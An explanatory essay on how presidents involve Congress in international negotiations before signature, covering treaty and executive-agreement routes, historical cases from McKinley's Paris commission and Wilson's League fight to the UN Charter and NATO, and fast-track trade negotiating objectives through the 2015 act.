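# Involving Congress in negotiations before an international agreement is signed

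## How Congress approves international agreements, and why presidents involve it early

In the United States, the president negotiates with other countries, and Congress, or the Senate alone, votes on many of the resulting agreements. By then, both governments have usually signed a final text. A senator who dislikes one clause can only oppose the whole agreement or try to attach a condition, which may require new negotiations. Presidents have therefore often involved members of Congress earlier, by briefing them during the talks, letting them observe, taking them along as advisers and sometimes making them negotiators. Congress has also written aims for future negotiations into law. "Early involvement" here means any part that members of Congress or their staff take in an agreement before it is signed.

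Presidents involve Congress early mostly for political reasons. The reference article *Advice and Consent* classes the practice among "political devices to improve the chances of obtaining consent", not as deference to the Constitution. It is less clear whether these devices do improve the chances.

### Three routes to a binding commitment

In US usage, a "treaty" is an agreement that the president submits to the Senate for its "advice and consent", or approval, under Article II of the Constitution, whereas in international law the word covers any binding agreement between states. Approval requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, the president needs 67 votes, and 34 opponents can block the treaty. The House of Representatives doesn't vote on the treaty itself,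 but it does vote on any money or new criminal law the treaty calls for, since lawyers generally agree that only an ordinary statute can provide those.

A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary majority in both houses. With every member voting, that means 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. It often needs 60 votes in the Senate, however, because senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. Senators can filibuster treaties too, but they seldom do because, as Ericson (1988) pointed out in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*, opponents with the 41 votes to keep a debate going already have more than enough to defeat the treaty. So an agreement often needs 60 Senate votes and a treaty 67, a smaller difference than the Constitution's text suggests. The difference grows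 to sixteen votes only where Congress has limited debate in advance. Congress has done this for trade agreements through trade promotion authority, a time-limited law that promises a vote without amendments if the president meets set conditions.

Congress can give this kind of approval before the talks, after them, or in two parts. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) gives the CLOUD Act as an example of advance approval. In that act, Congress authorized data-sharing agreements, but only with countries whose laws protect privacy and civil liberties to a set standard. Under other laws, the executive branch must send Congress the text and wait. Some of these agreements then take effect unless Congress votes to stop them, and others need a new vote of approval.

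A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress. The president concludes it on his own constitutional authority, which covers, for instance, the recognition of foreign governments. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) cites the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War as one example. If the president's authority over the subject is doubtful and Congress objects, a court might not uphold the agreement, and the limited case law suggests that the agreement could not override an existing act of Congress.

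| Route | Who votes | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Senate | 67 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement | House and Senate | 218 representatives and 51 senators, or 60 senators where a filibuster is possible |
| Sole executive agreement | Nobody | None |

Most US international agreements are executive agreements rather than treaties. Mulligan cites an estimate of more than 90 percent, which includes executive agreements authorized by an earlier treaty. Presidents also sign non-binding instruments, which need no approval.

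The president largely chooses how an agreement is approved. No court has ruled on which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties, and senators who want a vote have to press for one. In *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, an interview about his years drafting treaty conditions for senators, Rynearson recalled a Foreign Relations Committee chairman who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement.

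### From the opening of talks to entry into force

The executive branch opens the talks, though the idea may come from Congress. The president chooses the negotiators, gives them instructions and issues "full powers", a document certifying that they represent the United States. The negotiators agree on a text and sign it. Signing a treaty does not yet bind the country to it, but international law requires the country not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

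The president then sends the treaty, sometimes years later, to the Senate, where it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee can recommend it, report it without a recommendation, or take no action. *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a 2001 study for the U.S. Senate, found that the Senate has rarely rejected treaties formally, and that those without enough support have mostly stayed in committee, often for long periods, until a president withdrew them or a later treaty replaced them.

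If the committee reports the treaty, the full Senate takes its final vote on a resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent and states any conditions. Consent requires a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can add a condition. Some conditions only record how the Senate interprets a clause or instruct the president. Others, usually called reservations, change what the United States has promised, so the other country has to accept them. Either that country or the president may reject them. The Senate approved US tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil, both from the 1960s, with reservations that one side or the other would not accept, and neither treaty took effect.

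After the Senate's vote, the treaty returns to the president, who ratifies it by signing an instrument of ratification, which binds the country. The two governments then exchange these instruments, or, if there are many parties, each deposits its own with an agreed keeper such as the United Nations. The treaty enters into force on the terms it sets. News reports that "the Senate ratified" a treaty leave out the president's step. Rynearson states that the Senate "has no power to ratify treaties". Presidents have used their discretion not to ratify, as when William Howard Taft declined to ratify an arbitration agreement because he disliked the Senate's conditions.

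When a congressional-executive agreement needs approval after signature, Congress approves it by passing a bill. For trade agreements, this is called the implementing bill, and it also changes US law to fit the agreement.

### How early, and how much

The framers of the Constitution probably expected the Senate to take part in treaty negotiations from the start. In the 1780s a government had to ratify whatever its envoy had agreed to within his instructions, so a check after signature would have had little effect. With 26 members, the first Senate was also small enough to act as a council. But when George Washington went to the chamber in August 1789 for advice on treaties with southern Indian nations, the senators referred the matter to a committee, and he walked out. In 1792 he tried again in writing, sending the Senate his instructions for talks with Spain, and the Senate promised to consent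 to any treaty that conformed to them. But he soon began submitting finished texts. By 1846, when President Polk asked the Senate's advice on dividing the Oregon Territory before he signed a treaty with Britain, such requests were rare.

The Supreme Court has since described negotiation as the president's exclusive power. Congress therefore takes part in negotiations early at the president's invitation, or by offering something in return. The forms of involvement differ in how much control they give members over the agreement's text.

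Notice is the weakest form of involvement. The executive branch tells congressional leaders or committees that it intends to negotiate, as State Department procedures call for with significant new agreements, and members can then ask questions or hold a hearing. In briefings, officials also describe how the talks are going and hear members' reactions. Sometimes a law requires these discussions. From 1981, the International Financial Institutions Act required the administration to consult 16 specified members before, during and at the close of talks on new US money for the multilateral development banks.

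Baucus (2002), in *Statement for the Record by Senator Max Baucus on Congressional-Executive Consultations*, complained that even a hundred briefings would matter little if they amounted to "impressionistic summaries" and left no real chance to respond. He wanted members and staff to see draft US trade offers at least two weeks before the other side did. He also wanted them to observe the negotiations, a step beyond briefings. Observers do not speak for the United States, but they can hear the other side directly instead of relying on an official's account. The best-known example is the Senate Arms Control Observer Group, which the Senate created in January 1985 to follow and advise on US–Soviet arms talks.

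An adviser belongs to the US delegation and can argue about its position before the other side hears it. Congressional staff had this role at a world radio conference in 1992. A full delegate negotiates and may sign, which gives a member the most direct influence on the wording. It is also the most awkward role, because a delegate takes instructions from the president and later votes on the result as an independent legislator. The Constitution bars sitting members from holding another federal office, and some lawyers have thought that a place on a delegation is one. Senator James Bayard and House Speaker Henry Clay resigned from Congress to negotiate the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812. According to the U.S. Senate study, later practice largely settled the matter in favor of members keeping their seats, with adviser and observer roles as a compromise.

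Negotiating objectives set by law rank highest, because they apply to the whole delegation and the president loses something by ignoring them. Under trade promotion authority, he loses the fast vote without amendments. But the objectives bind him loosely, since the agreement only has to "make progress" toward them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that Congress may offer the president a faster vote for following its objectives, but may not stop him from giving up that vote and pursuing other objectives. One federal appeals court refused to enforce a law that ordered the Secretary of State to negotiate over sea turtles. The ranking is rough, because one stubborn senator on the delegation may well have more influence on a single clause than the statutory objectives do.

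### What a president might gain

Early involvement helps members learn the subject. Arms and trade agreements contain hundreds of technical provisions, and a senator who has followed the talks for two years can compare the final agreement with the alternatives the other side rejected. Baucus claimed that regular staff trips to Geneva during earlier trade rounds kept members well informed and helped secure their support. He was arguing for more access at the time, and he did not compare those rounds with agreements negotiated without such access.

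Members can also change the terms while that is still easy to do. Two governments can reopen a signed text if they must, but with many parties it is usually hopeless. For example, negotiators adopted a convention on mining in Antarctica in 1988. Congress objected after the signing and urged the administration to seek an indefinite ban on mining. Governments then negotiated a new agreement on environmental protection, which the Senate approved in 1992. An objection that reached the negotiators in 1987 might have saved some of that work, although it is hard to know whether other governments would have listened then.

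Senators who observe the talks can also vouch for the treaty. Most senators will never read the annexes, and they look to colleagues they trust. Unless the president's party holds 67 seats, the treaty needs votes from the other party, and a respected member of that party who has watched the talks can reassure colleagues more credibly than any administration official could. In 1850, Secretary of State John Clayton, who served a Whig president and faced a Democratic Senate, consulted senators of both parties over a treaty with Britain about a canal in Central America.

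The fourth benefit is that evidence of likely congressional approval can make foreign governments more willing to compromise. A government is reluctant to make its last, most painful concession to a president whose legislature may reject the agreement or demand more. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) cites this kind of reassurance to trading partners as a reason for trade promotion authority laws. Including senators in a delegation sends a weaker signal because they cannot commit their colleagues.

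### What it might cost

Leaks are the oldest worry about consulting Congress early. According to Ericson, Washington gave up on prior consultation partly because he feared that sensitive bargaining positions would get out and partly because the Senate tended to delay. A negotiator who asks for 200 inspections but has privately decided to accept 100 will get only 100 if the lower number leaks, and each additional person who reads the instructions adds to the risk.

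Involving Congress early also gives opponents time to organize. In December 1979, while governments were still negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, several senators attacked its seabed-mining provisions on the Senate floor and called their remarks "instructions" to the executive branch. Ronald Reagan decided against the convention in 1982. One could say that early opposition wrecked the agreement, or equally that senators changed its terms, since a 1994 supplement altered many of the provisions Americans had objected to. The Senate had still not voted on the convention and its supplement by the end of 2000.

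Members may also demand something unrelated to the agreement in return for their support, such as a dam, an appointment, or a weapons program. The formal stage has a modest safeguard. Ericson explained that a condition with no plausible relation to the treaty lacks legal force, and gave the imagined example of the Senate making its consent to a missile treaty depend on a new bridge over the Potomac. Nobody applies such a test to a private understanding reached before signature. Early involvement gives members more time to strike these bargains, though the president would face some of the same demands at the final vote.

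### The selection effect

Comparing approval rates for agreements with and without early congressional involvement can be a badly misleading way to judge whether the benefits of involvement outweigh its drawbacks. A selection effect distorts the comparison if the agreements in which Congress takes part early are the ones that were already likely to pass.

Suppose presidents sign 100 agreements, of which 50 are easy and have a 90 percent chance of approval, and 50 are hard and have a 40 percent chance. Involving Congress early doesn't change either chance, but presidents prefer to do it when approval is likely, so they do it for 40 of the easy agreements and only 10 of the hard ones.

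| Invented figures | Congress involved early | Congress not involved early |
|---|---|---|
| Easy agreements approved | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Hard agreements approved | 4 of 10 | 16 of 40 |
| All agreements approved | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 30 percentage points in favor of a practice that had no effect. The gap disappears in the first two rows, which compare agreements of similar difficulty. That comparison is difficult with real agreements, because nobody classifies them as easy or hard beforehand, and anyone who does so afterwards already knows how the vote went.

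The bias can also make early involvement look worse than it is. Clayton consulted Democrats because he expected trouble. If presidents involve Congress mostly in hard cases, the two columns of the invented table switch places, and the practice looks damaging even if it is harmless or useful. Counting only Senate votes is a separate problem, because treaties without enough support usually never get a vote. A fair comparison must include all the agreements presidents signed, even those that never got out of committee or that the president never submitted.

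## Senators as negotiators, 1898 to 1949

The peace treaty with Spain was going to be hard to get through the Senate. The United States had gone to war in 1898 over Cuba, and President William McKinley came to want the Philippines as well, which many Democrats and some of his fellow Republicans saw as the start of an empire. His party held far fewer than two-thirds of the Senate's 90 seats. In September 1898 he appointed three sitting senators to the five-man commission that negotiated with Spain in Paris. They were Cushman Davis of Minnesota, chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations; William Frye of Maine, the president pro tempore, who presides when the vice president is away; and George Gray of Delaware, a Democrat.

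The commissioners worked under close orders. The Office of the Historian's *Correspondence with the United States Peace Commissioners at Paris, 1898* includes telegrams for every day from October 23 to October 30, the week McKinley decided how much of the Philippines to demand. The commissioners cabled home separate opinions, with Senators Davis and Frye wanting the whole archipelago and Senator Gray wanting none of it. McKinley ordered them to insist on all of it. Zelikow, in *Why Did America Cross the Pacific?*, traces the decision to a series of deliberate choices by McKinley, so the senators seem to have advised on the most disputed term without deciding it.

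The commission signed the treaty on December 10, and Davis then sponsored the resolution of ratification in the Senate. It passed on February 6, 1899, by 57 votes to 27, according to Voteview's *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 349*. It needed 56 of the 84 votes cast, so two senators changing sides would have defeated it. The same day, the Democrat Arthur Gorman proposed an amendment under which Spain would give up the Philippines, as it was giving up Cuba, without ceding them to the United States. The amendment failed by 30 votes to 53, according to Voteview. Its 30 supporters could have blocked the treaty by all voting against it, but at least three did not.

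The margin was so thin that almost anything could have decided the vote. ProQuest's *56th Congress* notes that fighting between American and Filipino forces had broken out at Manila on February 4. A press cable in a New Zealand newspaper, Papers Past's *Ratified at Last*, reported that two votes had been in doubt until news of the fighting "practically decided the question". Gray's vote is the best evidence that including senators in the Paris negotiations mattered, because he had argued against taking the islands and then voted for the treaty he had signed. But McKinley made him a federal appeals judge within weeks of the vote, which makes Gray's support harder to interpret, whether or not anyone had promised him the post.

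### Two objections to senators as delegates

The framers had worried about presidents winning over legislators with appointments. British kings had done so in the eighteenth century by giving lucrative offices to members of the House of Commons, as the National Constitution Center explains. The framers therefore barred members of Congress from holding another federal office, in the Incompatibility Clause of Article I, Section 6 of the Constitution. This rule was milder than an earlier draft, described in the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 34*, that would have kept senators out of federal office for a year after they left the Senate. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina called such a ban degrading and proposed an incompatibility rule instead.

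The clause would plainly stop a senator from serving as secretary of state, but whether it bars him from a three-month peace commission depends on what counts as an office. Congress has decided this post by post, in disputes over whether to seat or expel a member. According to Justia's *Disabilities of Members*, Congress has let members serve as visitors to the service academies, as directors of public institutions, and as unpaid members of temporary commissions. But Willoughby, in *Disqualification Of Congressmen To Hold Federal Office*, noted that Congress declared members' seats vacant when they accepted army commissions.

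A treaty commission falls between these cases. It is temporary and has a single task, but its members exercise executive power on the president's instructions. Defenders of the practice could add that presidents had seldom treated their negotiators as regular officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) reports that in 1888, supporters of a disputed fisheries treaty counted 438 negotiators whom presidents had sent abroad since 1789 without Senate confirmation, and only 35 with it. No court has settled the matter, and it has been hard to see how one would since 1974, when the Supreme Court held that ordinary citizens could not sue to enforce the clause.

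The other objection is that a senator who has negotiated on the president's instructions will later judge his own work. This objection does not depend on the wording of the clause. George Hoar of Massachusetts, a Republican who opposed taking the Philippines, was among the senators who disliked McKinley's appointments for this reason. The usual reply is that a senator can insist on his independence while on the delegation and has a duty to vote as he sees fit once home. Both points are true, but a delegate who votes against a treaty he has signed has to explain himself, and presidents appointed senators partly because that is awkward.

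Henry Cabot Lodge, the other senator from Massachusetts, seems to have had no such scruples. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt appointed him to the tribunal that settled the Alaska boundary with Canada, and he served without leaving the Senate. In an essay of about that time, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, he called a signed treaty "a mere project for a treaty" until the Senate consented. He regarded Senate amendments as proposals from the other half of the American treaty-making power, which a foreign government had no more right to resent than any other offer made during the talks.

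### Wilson goes to Paris without senators

Woodrow Wilson held nearly the opposite view. A former professor of government, he wrote in 1908 that a president need not disclose any step of a negotiation until it was complete, by which time the country would be virtually committed. In December 1918 he sailed to Paris to negotiate the peace with Germany himself. Republicans had just won control of the Senate, and Lodge was about to become chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, but Wilson took no senators with him. The only Republican among the five American commissioners, Henry White, was a retired diplomat with little standing in the party.

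Senators had a chance to object before the treaty was signed. Wilson came home for a short visit in February 1919 with a draft covenant, or charter, for a League of Nations and discussed it over dinner with members of the two congressional committees on foreign affairs. A few days later, in early March, Lodge read a statement on the Senate floor that became known as the "round robin", an old name for a petition with many signatures. The signers, all Republican senators or senators-elect, rejected the League "in the form now proposed" and wanted peace with Germany settled first. They made up more than a third of the incoming Senate, enough to block a treaty.

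Wilson told an audience in New York that he would tie the League of Nations covenant so tightly to the peace treaty that nobody could cut it out. But back in Paris, he asked for changes that American critics had demanded. The final covenant allowed members to withdraw, kept the League out of domestic matters and recognized the Monroe Doctrine, the old US policy against European interference in the Americas. The other governments knew how badly he needed these changes, which probably weakened his bargaining position on other questions. The Senate therefore influenced the text before Wilson signed it on June 28, 1919, although no senators took part in the negotiations.

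According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Lodge delayed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 by reading it aloud for two weeks, sometimes to an empty committee room, and then holding six weeks of public hearings. In August, Wilson answered the committee's questions in person at the White House, as he might have done before he signed the treaty. The treaty reached the Senate floor in September. In November, the Senate voted for the first time in its history to cut off a debate.

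By then Lodge had fourteen reservations. The most important concerned Article X of the covenant, in which members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against outside attack. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States would have no such obligation unless Congress accepted it in each case. The resolution also made US ratification depend on written acceptance of the reservations by at least three of the four main allied powers (Lodge 1919, in *The Senate and the League of Nations*).

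On November 19, 1919, the Senate rejected the treaty with Lodge's reservations by 39 votes to 55, and then without them by 38 to 53, according to the U.S. Senate's history of the debate. Wilson had urged Democrats to vote against the version with reservations, and most did. So did the "irreconcilables", some sixteen senators, nearly all Republicans, who opposed the League in any form. In March 1920 the Senate voted again on the treaty, with revised reservations. The vote was 49 to 35 in favor, seven short of two-thirds, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*.

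### Would a seat for Lodge have changed the result?

Many people blamed the treaty's defeat on Wilson's decision to leave the senators at home, but that does not explain the pattern of the votes very well. Most of the 35 senators who defeated the treaty in March 1920 were Democrats following Wilson. Seven of them could have saved it by changing sides, although he might then have refused to ratify it with the reservations attached. Teaching American History's *Wilson’s Failure?* gives the common version, in which Wilson came home to a Republican Senate "full of men he had snubbed". He did snub them, which was careless because he needed Republican votes.

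Wilson and Lodge also had a real disagreement over Article X. Wilson called the article the heart of the covenant and thought that a promise with an exception for Congress was hardly a promise. Lodge thought that only Congress could send Americans to war and that no treaty should suggest otherwise. If Wilson had taken him to Paris, Lodge would have been a delegate with instructions to defend an article he opposed, and he could have resigned in protest, with the added authority of having been there. Or Wilson could have given way on Article X in February instead of losing over it in November. But he later refused two clear chances to accept roughly that bargain, when the alternative was defeat.

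Lodge's motives were mixed. He detested Wilson, he had a party to hold together, and he had spoken in favor of some kind of league as recently as May 1916. The Council on Foreign Relations judges that the intellectual dispute mattered as much as the partisanship. If that is right, a seat at the negotiations might have softened the opposition that came from pride and party without changing Lodge's intellectual objections.

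There is a better case for including one of the "mild reservationists", about a dozen Republican senators who wanted the League with modest changes. As a member of the delegation, he might have worked out language on Article X before both sides had committed to their positions, and might then have defended it to colleagues as his own. This is speculative, and Wilson would still have had to be willing to listen. But it suggests that the usual lesson focuses on the wrong senator. Lodge was the obvious choice by rank, but Wilson had a better chance of winning other senators' votes.

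### Harding and Hoover bring senators back

Warren Harding had sat on the Committee on Foreign Relations during the fight over the League, and as president, unlike Wilson, he included senators in negotiations. When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets, he made Lodge a delegate, together with Oscar Underwood of Alabama, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The conference ran into 1922 and produced four treaties.

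The treaty limiting battleships had almost no opponents in the Senate, but the Four-Power Treaty met more opposition. The United States, Britain, Japan and France agreed in it to respect each other's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult if anyone threatened them. To several senators this looked like Article X again. Lodge, who had presented the text to the conference, now had to defend it against suspicions he had done much to encourage. Harding once told reporters that the treaty did not cover Japan's home islands, and his own delegates, senators among them, had to correct him.

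The treaty passed with only a few votes to spare. Most Democrats voted against it despite Underwood, but it would have failed without the minority who voted in favor, and giving their party's leader a seat plausibly helped win those votes. Lodge's change of side is weak evidence of the effect of being a delegate, because this treaty gave him what he had asked for in 1919 and came from a president of his own party. It required only consultation, and the Senate attached a reservation denying any commitment to use force or join in any defense.

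Herbert Hoover repeated the arrangement for the London naval conference of 1930, with David Reed, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, who by then led the Senate Democrats. This time, including senators caused trouble, because Reed and Robinson had seen papers that their fellow senators could not see. Members of the Committee on Foreign Relations asked for the telegrams and memoranda from the negotiations, and Hoover refused to hand over the full record. The Senate approved the treaty by a wide margin in July 1930, but it added an understanding that no secret agreements modified the text.

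### The UN Charter

Franklin Roosevelt's administration brought senators into its planning for the postwar world more than three years before World War II ended. In May 1942, the State Department invited Tom Connally of Texas, the Democratic chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, and Warren Austin of Vermont, a Republican, to join its planning committee. Members of both houses joined later. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bipartisan group of eight was meeting weekly on plans for the United Nations by 1944. The Service considers the UN Charter one of the best examples of congressional views shaping an agreement.

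Four of the eight American delegates to the San Francisco conference in 1945 were members of Congress. Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, came from the Senate, and Sol Bloom and Charles Eaton came from the House. The House would not vote on the Charter as a treaty, but it would have to fund US membership. Vandenberg had opposed US involvement abroad before the war and had only recently renounced that position. He accepted the seat after Roosevelt assured him that he could speak his mind, which was one way to address the old concern that a senator serving as a delegate would have to follow the president's instructions.

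Vandenberg used that freedom to seek a change to the draft Charter, which left regional military action to the Security Council, where any of five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could veto it. He and Latin American governments wanted the countries of the Americas to be able to defend one another without the Council's permission. The conference added Article 51, which preserves the right of "individual or collective self-defence". All four members of Congress on the US delegation signed the Charter, and in July 1945 the Senate approved it by a vote usually given as 89 to 2.

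That vote differed from the defeats of 1919 and 1920 for reasons besides the delegation. The war had changed many minds, including Vandenberg's, and the Senate had already endorsed an international organization by resolution in 1943. The Charter also avoided the problem of Article X. The United States had a veto in the Security Council, so the Council could not order it into a war, and Congress kept control over whether to supply troops under a later agreement. The members of Congress who met in 1944 had looked for safeguards of this kind. Their early involvement probably helped most by getting objectionable terms out of the draft, which left less to fight about when the Senate voted.

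### The Senate states its terms in advance

Two years later, in Rio de Janeiro, Vandenberg, Connally and Bloom signed the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance, which relied on Article 51. It treated an attack on one American country as an attack on all, but it did not require any country to use force without its own consent. In 1948 governments in Western Europe, frightened by the Soviet Union, wanted the United States to make a similar promise, as firm as possible.

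Vandenberg, by then chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations, took a new approach to this request. Rather than ask for a seat at the talks, he worked with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, to draft a resolution advising the president on what sort of alliance to seek. The Senate passed it by a large majority in June 1948, before the main talks began. The Vandenberg Resolution recommended that the United States associate itself with regional defense arrangements "by constitutional process", a phrase that preserved the role of Congress. The arrangements had to affect US national security, fit within the UN Charter, and rest on "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid", so that the Europeans would not leave their defense to the Americans.

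The Senate resolution of 1948 resembled the Senate's response when George Washington consulted it in 1792 about talks with Spain, except that the resolution did not promise consent in advance. It needed only a simple majority and did not bind the president either. It was useful mostly because American negotiators could tell the Europeans which terms the Senate would want and cite the vote as evidence. No senator joined the delegation, so the question of the Incompatibility Clause did not arise.

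The resolution did not settle the wording of the mutual defense commitment. Western European countries had promised one another "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power" in the Brussels Treaty of March 1948. When similar wording appeared in drafts of the North Atlantic Treaty, Connally and Vandenberg objected that it would commit the country to war without a vote of Congress. The committee met often with State Department officials and suggested specific language for the text. In the final version, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary" and carries out the treaty in accordance with its own constitutional processes. Lodge had wanted to attach a similar principle to Article X thirty years earlier, but this time the other governments accepted it before they signed.

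The Senate approved the treaty in July 1949, by a vote usually given as 82 to 13. Fear of the Soviet Union explains much of that majority, and the wording on the use of force made it easier for doubtful senators to vote for it. Robert Taft of Ohio, the best known of the opponents, objected instead to the phrase about self-help and mutual aid, which the treaty had taken from the resolution. He argued that it would oblige the United States to arm its allies.

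## Negotiating objectives in trade law, 1974 to 2026

In the Vandenberg Resolution, the Senate advised the president but promised him nothing in return for following the advice. In 1974 Congress made a firmer bargain with the president over trade, first called "fast track" and later "trade promotion authority". The bargain grew out of a failure in the 1960s, when Congress declined to carry out promises that American negotiators had made abroad.

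### Why Congress created fast track

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and until the 1930s Congress set tariffs itself, product by product. In 1934, after the steep Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 and several years of depression, Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts and put them into effect by proclamation. It limited the size of the cuts and the time the president had to make them, but it did not vote on each agreement. Presidents used this power in five rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar agreement on trade.

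The sixth round, from 1964 to 1967, was named after President Kennedy and also dealt with nontariff barriers, meaning rules and practices other than tariffs that keep imports out. The Senate Finance Committee (2015), in *The Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015*, describes two commitments by American negotiators that went wrong. They agreed to a code limiting antidumping duties, the extra tariffs that governments put on imports sold at unfairly low prices. They also agreed to end the American Selling Price, a way of valuing some imports that mostly protected the US chemical industry. Customs officers applied the tariff to the price of a competing American product instead of the price of the import. If a German dye cost $1.00, the American equivalent cost $1.50, and the tariff was 40 percent, the importer would pay a tariff of 60 cents instead of 40.

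Many members of Congress thought the president had exceeded his authority, though the law arguably supported him because it let him negotiate over any duty "or other import restriction". Congress never passed the legislation to carry out either commitment. European governments had made some of their tariff cuts on chemicals conditional on the end of the American Selling Price, so those cuts lapsed.

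Foreign governments now had good reason to doubt that the United States would carry out agreements it signed on anything except tariffs. Yet Congress did not think it could let the president change domestic law by proclamation, as it let him change tariff rates. In the early 1970s the House passed a bill that came close to allowing this, since nontariff agreements would have taken effect unless Congress voted to stop them, but the Senate would not agree.

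Under the Trade Act of 1974, Congress would always vote on such an agreement, but by a fixed date and without amendments. In return, the president had to consult the relevant committees before and during the talks and give at least 90 days' notice before signing. Forty years later, writing in support of a renewal, the Finance Committee recalled that there was little controversy at the time and that most people thought Congress had gained influence. The committee had reason to describe the bargain favorably, but the first vote under the new procedure was indeed calm.

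That vote was on the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979. Because Congress could not amend the implementing bill once the president submitted it, the Finance Committee insisted on helping to write it beforehand. Committees in both houses worked through a draft, voted on changes, and held a mock conference to settle the differences between the House and the Senate. President Carter then submitted a bill based on the results. Members call this process a "mock markup" (a markup is the meeting where a committee edits a bill). No law requires it and the president may ignore its results, but it became customary. It gives members a say in how US law will change, though it usually comes too late to affect the agreement itself. The 1979 bill abolished the American Selling Price, twelve years after the United States had agreed to do so.

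### The 2015 act, step by step

Congress has renewed the procedure several times, most recently in June 2015. The Senate passed an earlier version of that renewal by 62 votes to 37, according to the Congressional Research Service, but House opponents blocked it by voting down a companion program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Congressional leaders then moved the trade provisions into an unrelated bill on pensions for police officers and firefighters, so the procedure's most recent rules are in the U.S. Congress' *Defending Public Safety Employees' Retirement Act* (2015).

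The act begins with Congress's objectives for trade agreements. Thirteen are overall objectives, such as more open markets and higher living standards, and twenty-one are "principal" objectives on particular subjects, including farm goods, patents, digital trade, labor and currency. The rest of the act is mostly a schedule for the president and the US Trade Representative, who runs trade negotiations.

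| When | What the president or the Trade Representative had to do |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days before talks opened | Notify Congress of the opening date and the specific US objectives |
| At least 30 days before talks opened | Publish a detailed summary of those objectives |
| During the talks | Consult the committees and advisory groups, and show documents to members who asked |
| At least 180 days before signing | Report any proposals that might change US laws against dumped or subsidized imports |
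| At least 90 days before signing | Notify Congress of the intention to sign |
| At least 60 days before signing | Publish the text |
| Within 60 days after signing | List the changes that the agreement would require in US law |
| At least 30 days before submitting the bill | Send Congress the final text and a draft plan for carrying it out |

Each house had an advisory group on negotiations. It included the chairman and senior minority member of the committee in charge of taxes and tariffs (Ways and Means in the House, Finance in the Senate) and three other members of that committee, at most two of them from the same party. The leaders of every other committee whose laws the agreement might affect, or their deputies, also belonged to the group. The groups received briefings on a fixed timetable, more often as the talks neared their end, and a majority of either group could demand a meeting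 with the president.

The Trade Representative had to accredit all these members as official advisers to the US delegation. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate could designate others, who received the same status. Congress later upgraded the designated advisers' title to "a delegate and official adviser", the wording in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), but their role is still to consult and advise. These members have less power than the senators McKinley sent to Paris in 1898, but since they do not sign the agreement, they can more easily vote against it.

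Any member of Congress, and any staff with security clearances, could ask to see documents from the negotiations, including classified ones. This partly met Senator Baucus's 2002 request, but the act set no deadline for showing members US offers before the other side saw them. It required the Trade Representative only to consult "closely and on a timely basis". During the talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned agreement among twelve countries, members could read the draft in a guarded room at the Capitol but could not take their notes away. This was much more useful to members who already knew which clause worried them than to those trying to understand thousands of pages.

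Publishing the text before signature let outside experts read it too. Negotiators could in principle still have changed it, but by then the governments had traded clauses with each other and had little wish to start again. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, also assessed the agreement's economic effects, but its report was not due until 105 days after signing.

The implementing bill could approve the agreement, but it could change US law only where this was "strictly necessary or appropriate". Congress needed such a limit because drafters might be tempted to put unrelated measures in a bill that nobody can amend. The act also denied legal effect to side agreements that the president had not disclosed before the bill was introduced. The Senate had shown the same concern in 1930, when it added its understanding about secret agreements to the London naval treaty.

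Once leaders in Congress introduced the bill, the deadlines from the 1974 act began to run. House committees had 45 days in session, after which the bill went to the floor automatically, and the House then had 15 days to vote. The Senate's committee normally had another 15 days and the full Senate 15 more. The total was 90 days at most, but since only days in session counted, it could take much of a year. Each house could debate the bill for up to 20 hours, and a simple majority was enough to pass it. The president, however, had no deadline for submitting the bill after signing the agreement, so he could wait for a friendlier Congress or never submit it.

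### How much freedom an objective leaves

The currency objective shows how loosely Congress worded its aims. A country can make its exports cheaper by keeping the value of its currency artificially low, and in 2015 many members wanted trade agreements to forbid this, with penalties. The Obama administration warned that demanding this could wreck the Trans-Pacific talks. The act says that countries should avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, and it lists ways to achieve this: "cooperative mechanisms, enforceable rules, reporting, monitoring, transparency, or other means, as appropriate".

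That list includes enforceable rules and promises to publish statistics, and "other means, as appropriate" lets the president choose something else. The agreement also only had to make progress toward the objective. In the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the governments put their promises on currency in a separate declaration that nobody could enforce through the agreement. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced an older agreement among the three countries in 2020, has a chapter on currency, but a government can bring a formal dispute only over the duties to publish and report. The Obama administration, which negotiated the first agreement, and the Trump administration, which negotiated the second, could both claim to have met the same objective.

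Vague wording has some advantages. The statute is public, so other governments would learn from an exact demand what the American negotiator could not give up, and they would demand major concessions in return for it. With a looser objective, the negotiator still knows what members care about, and members still have something specific to complain about if the result is weak.

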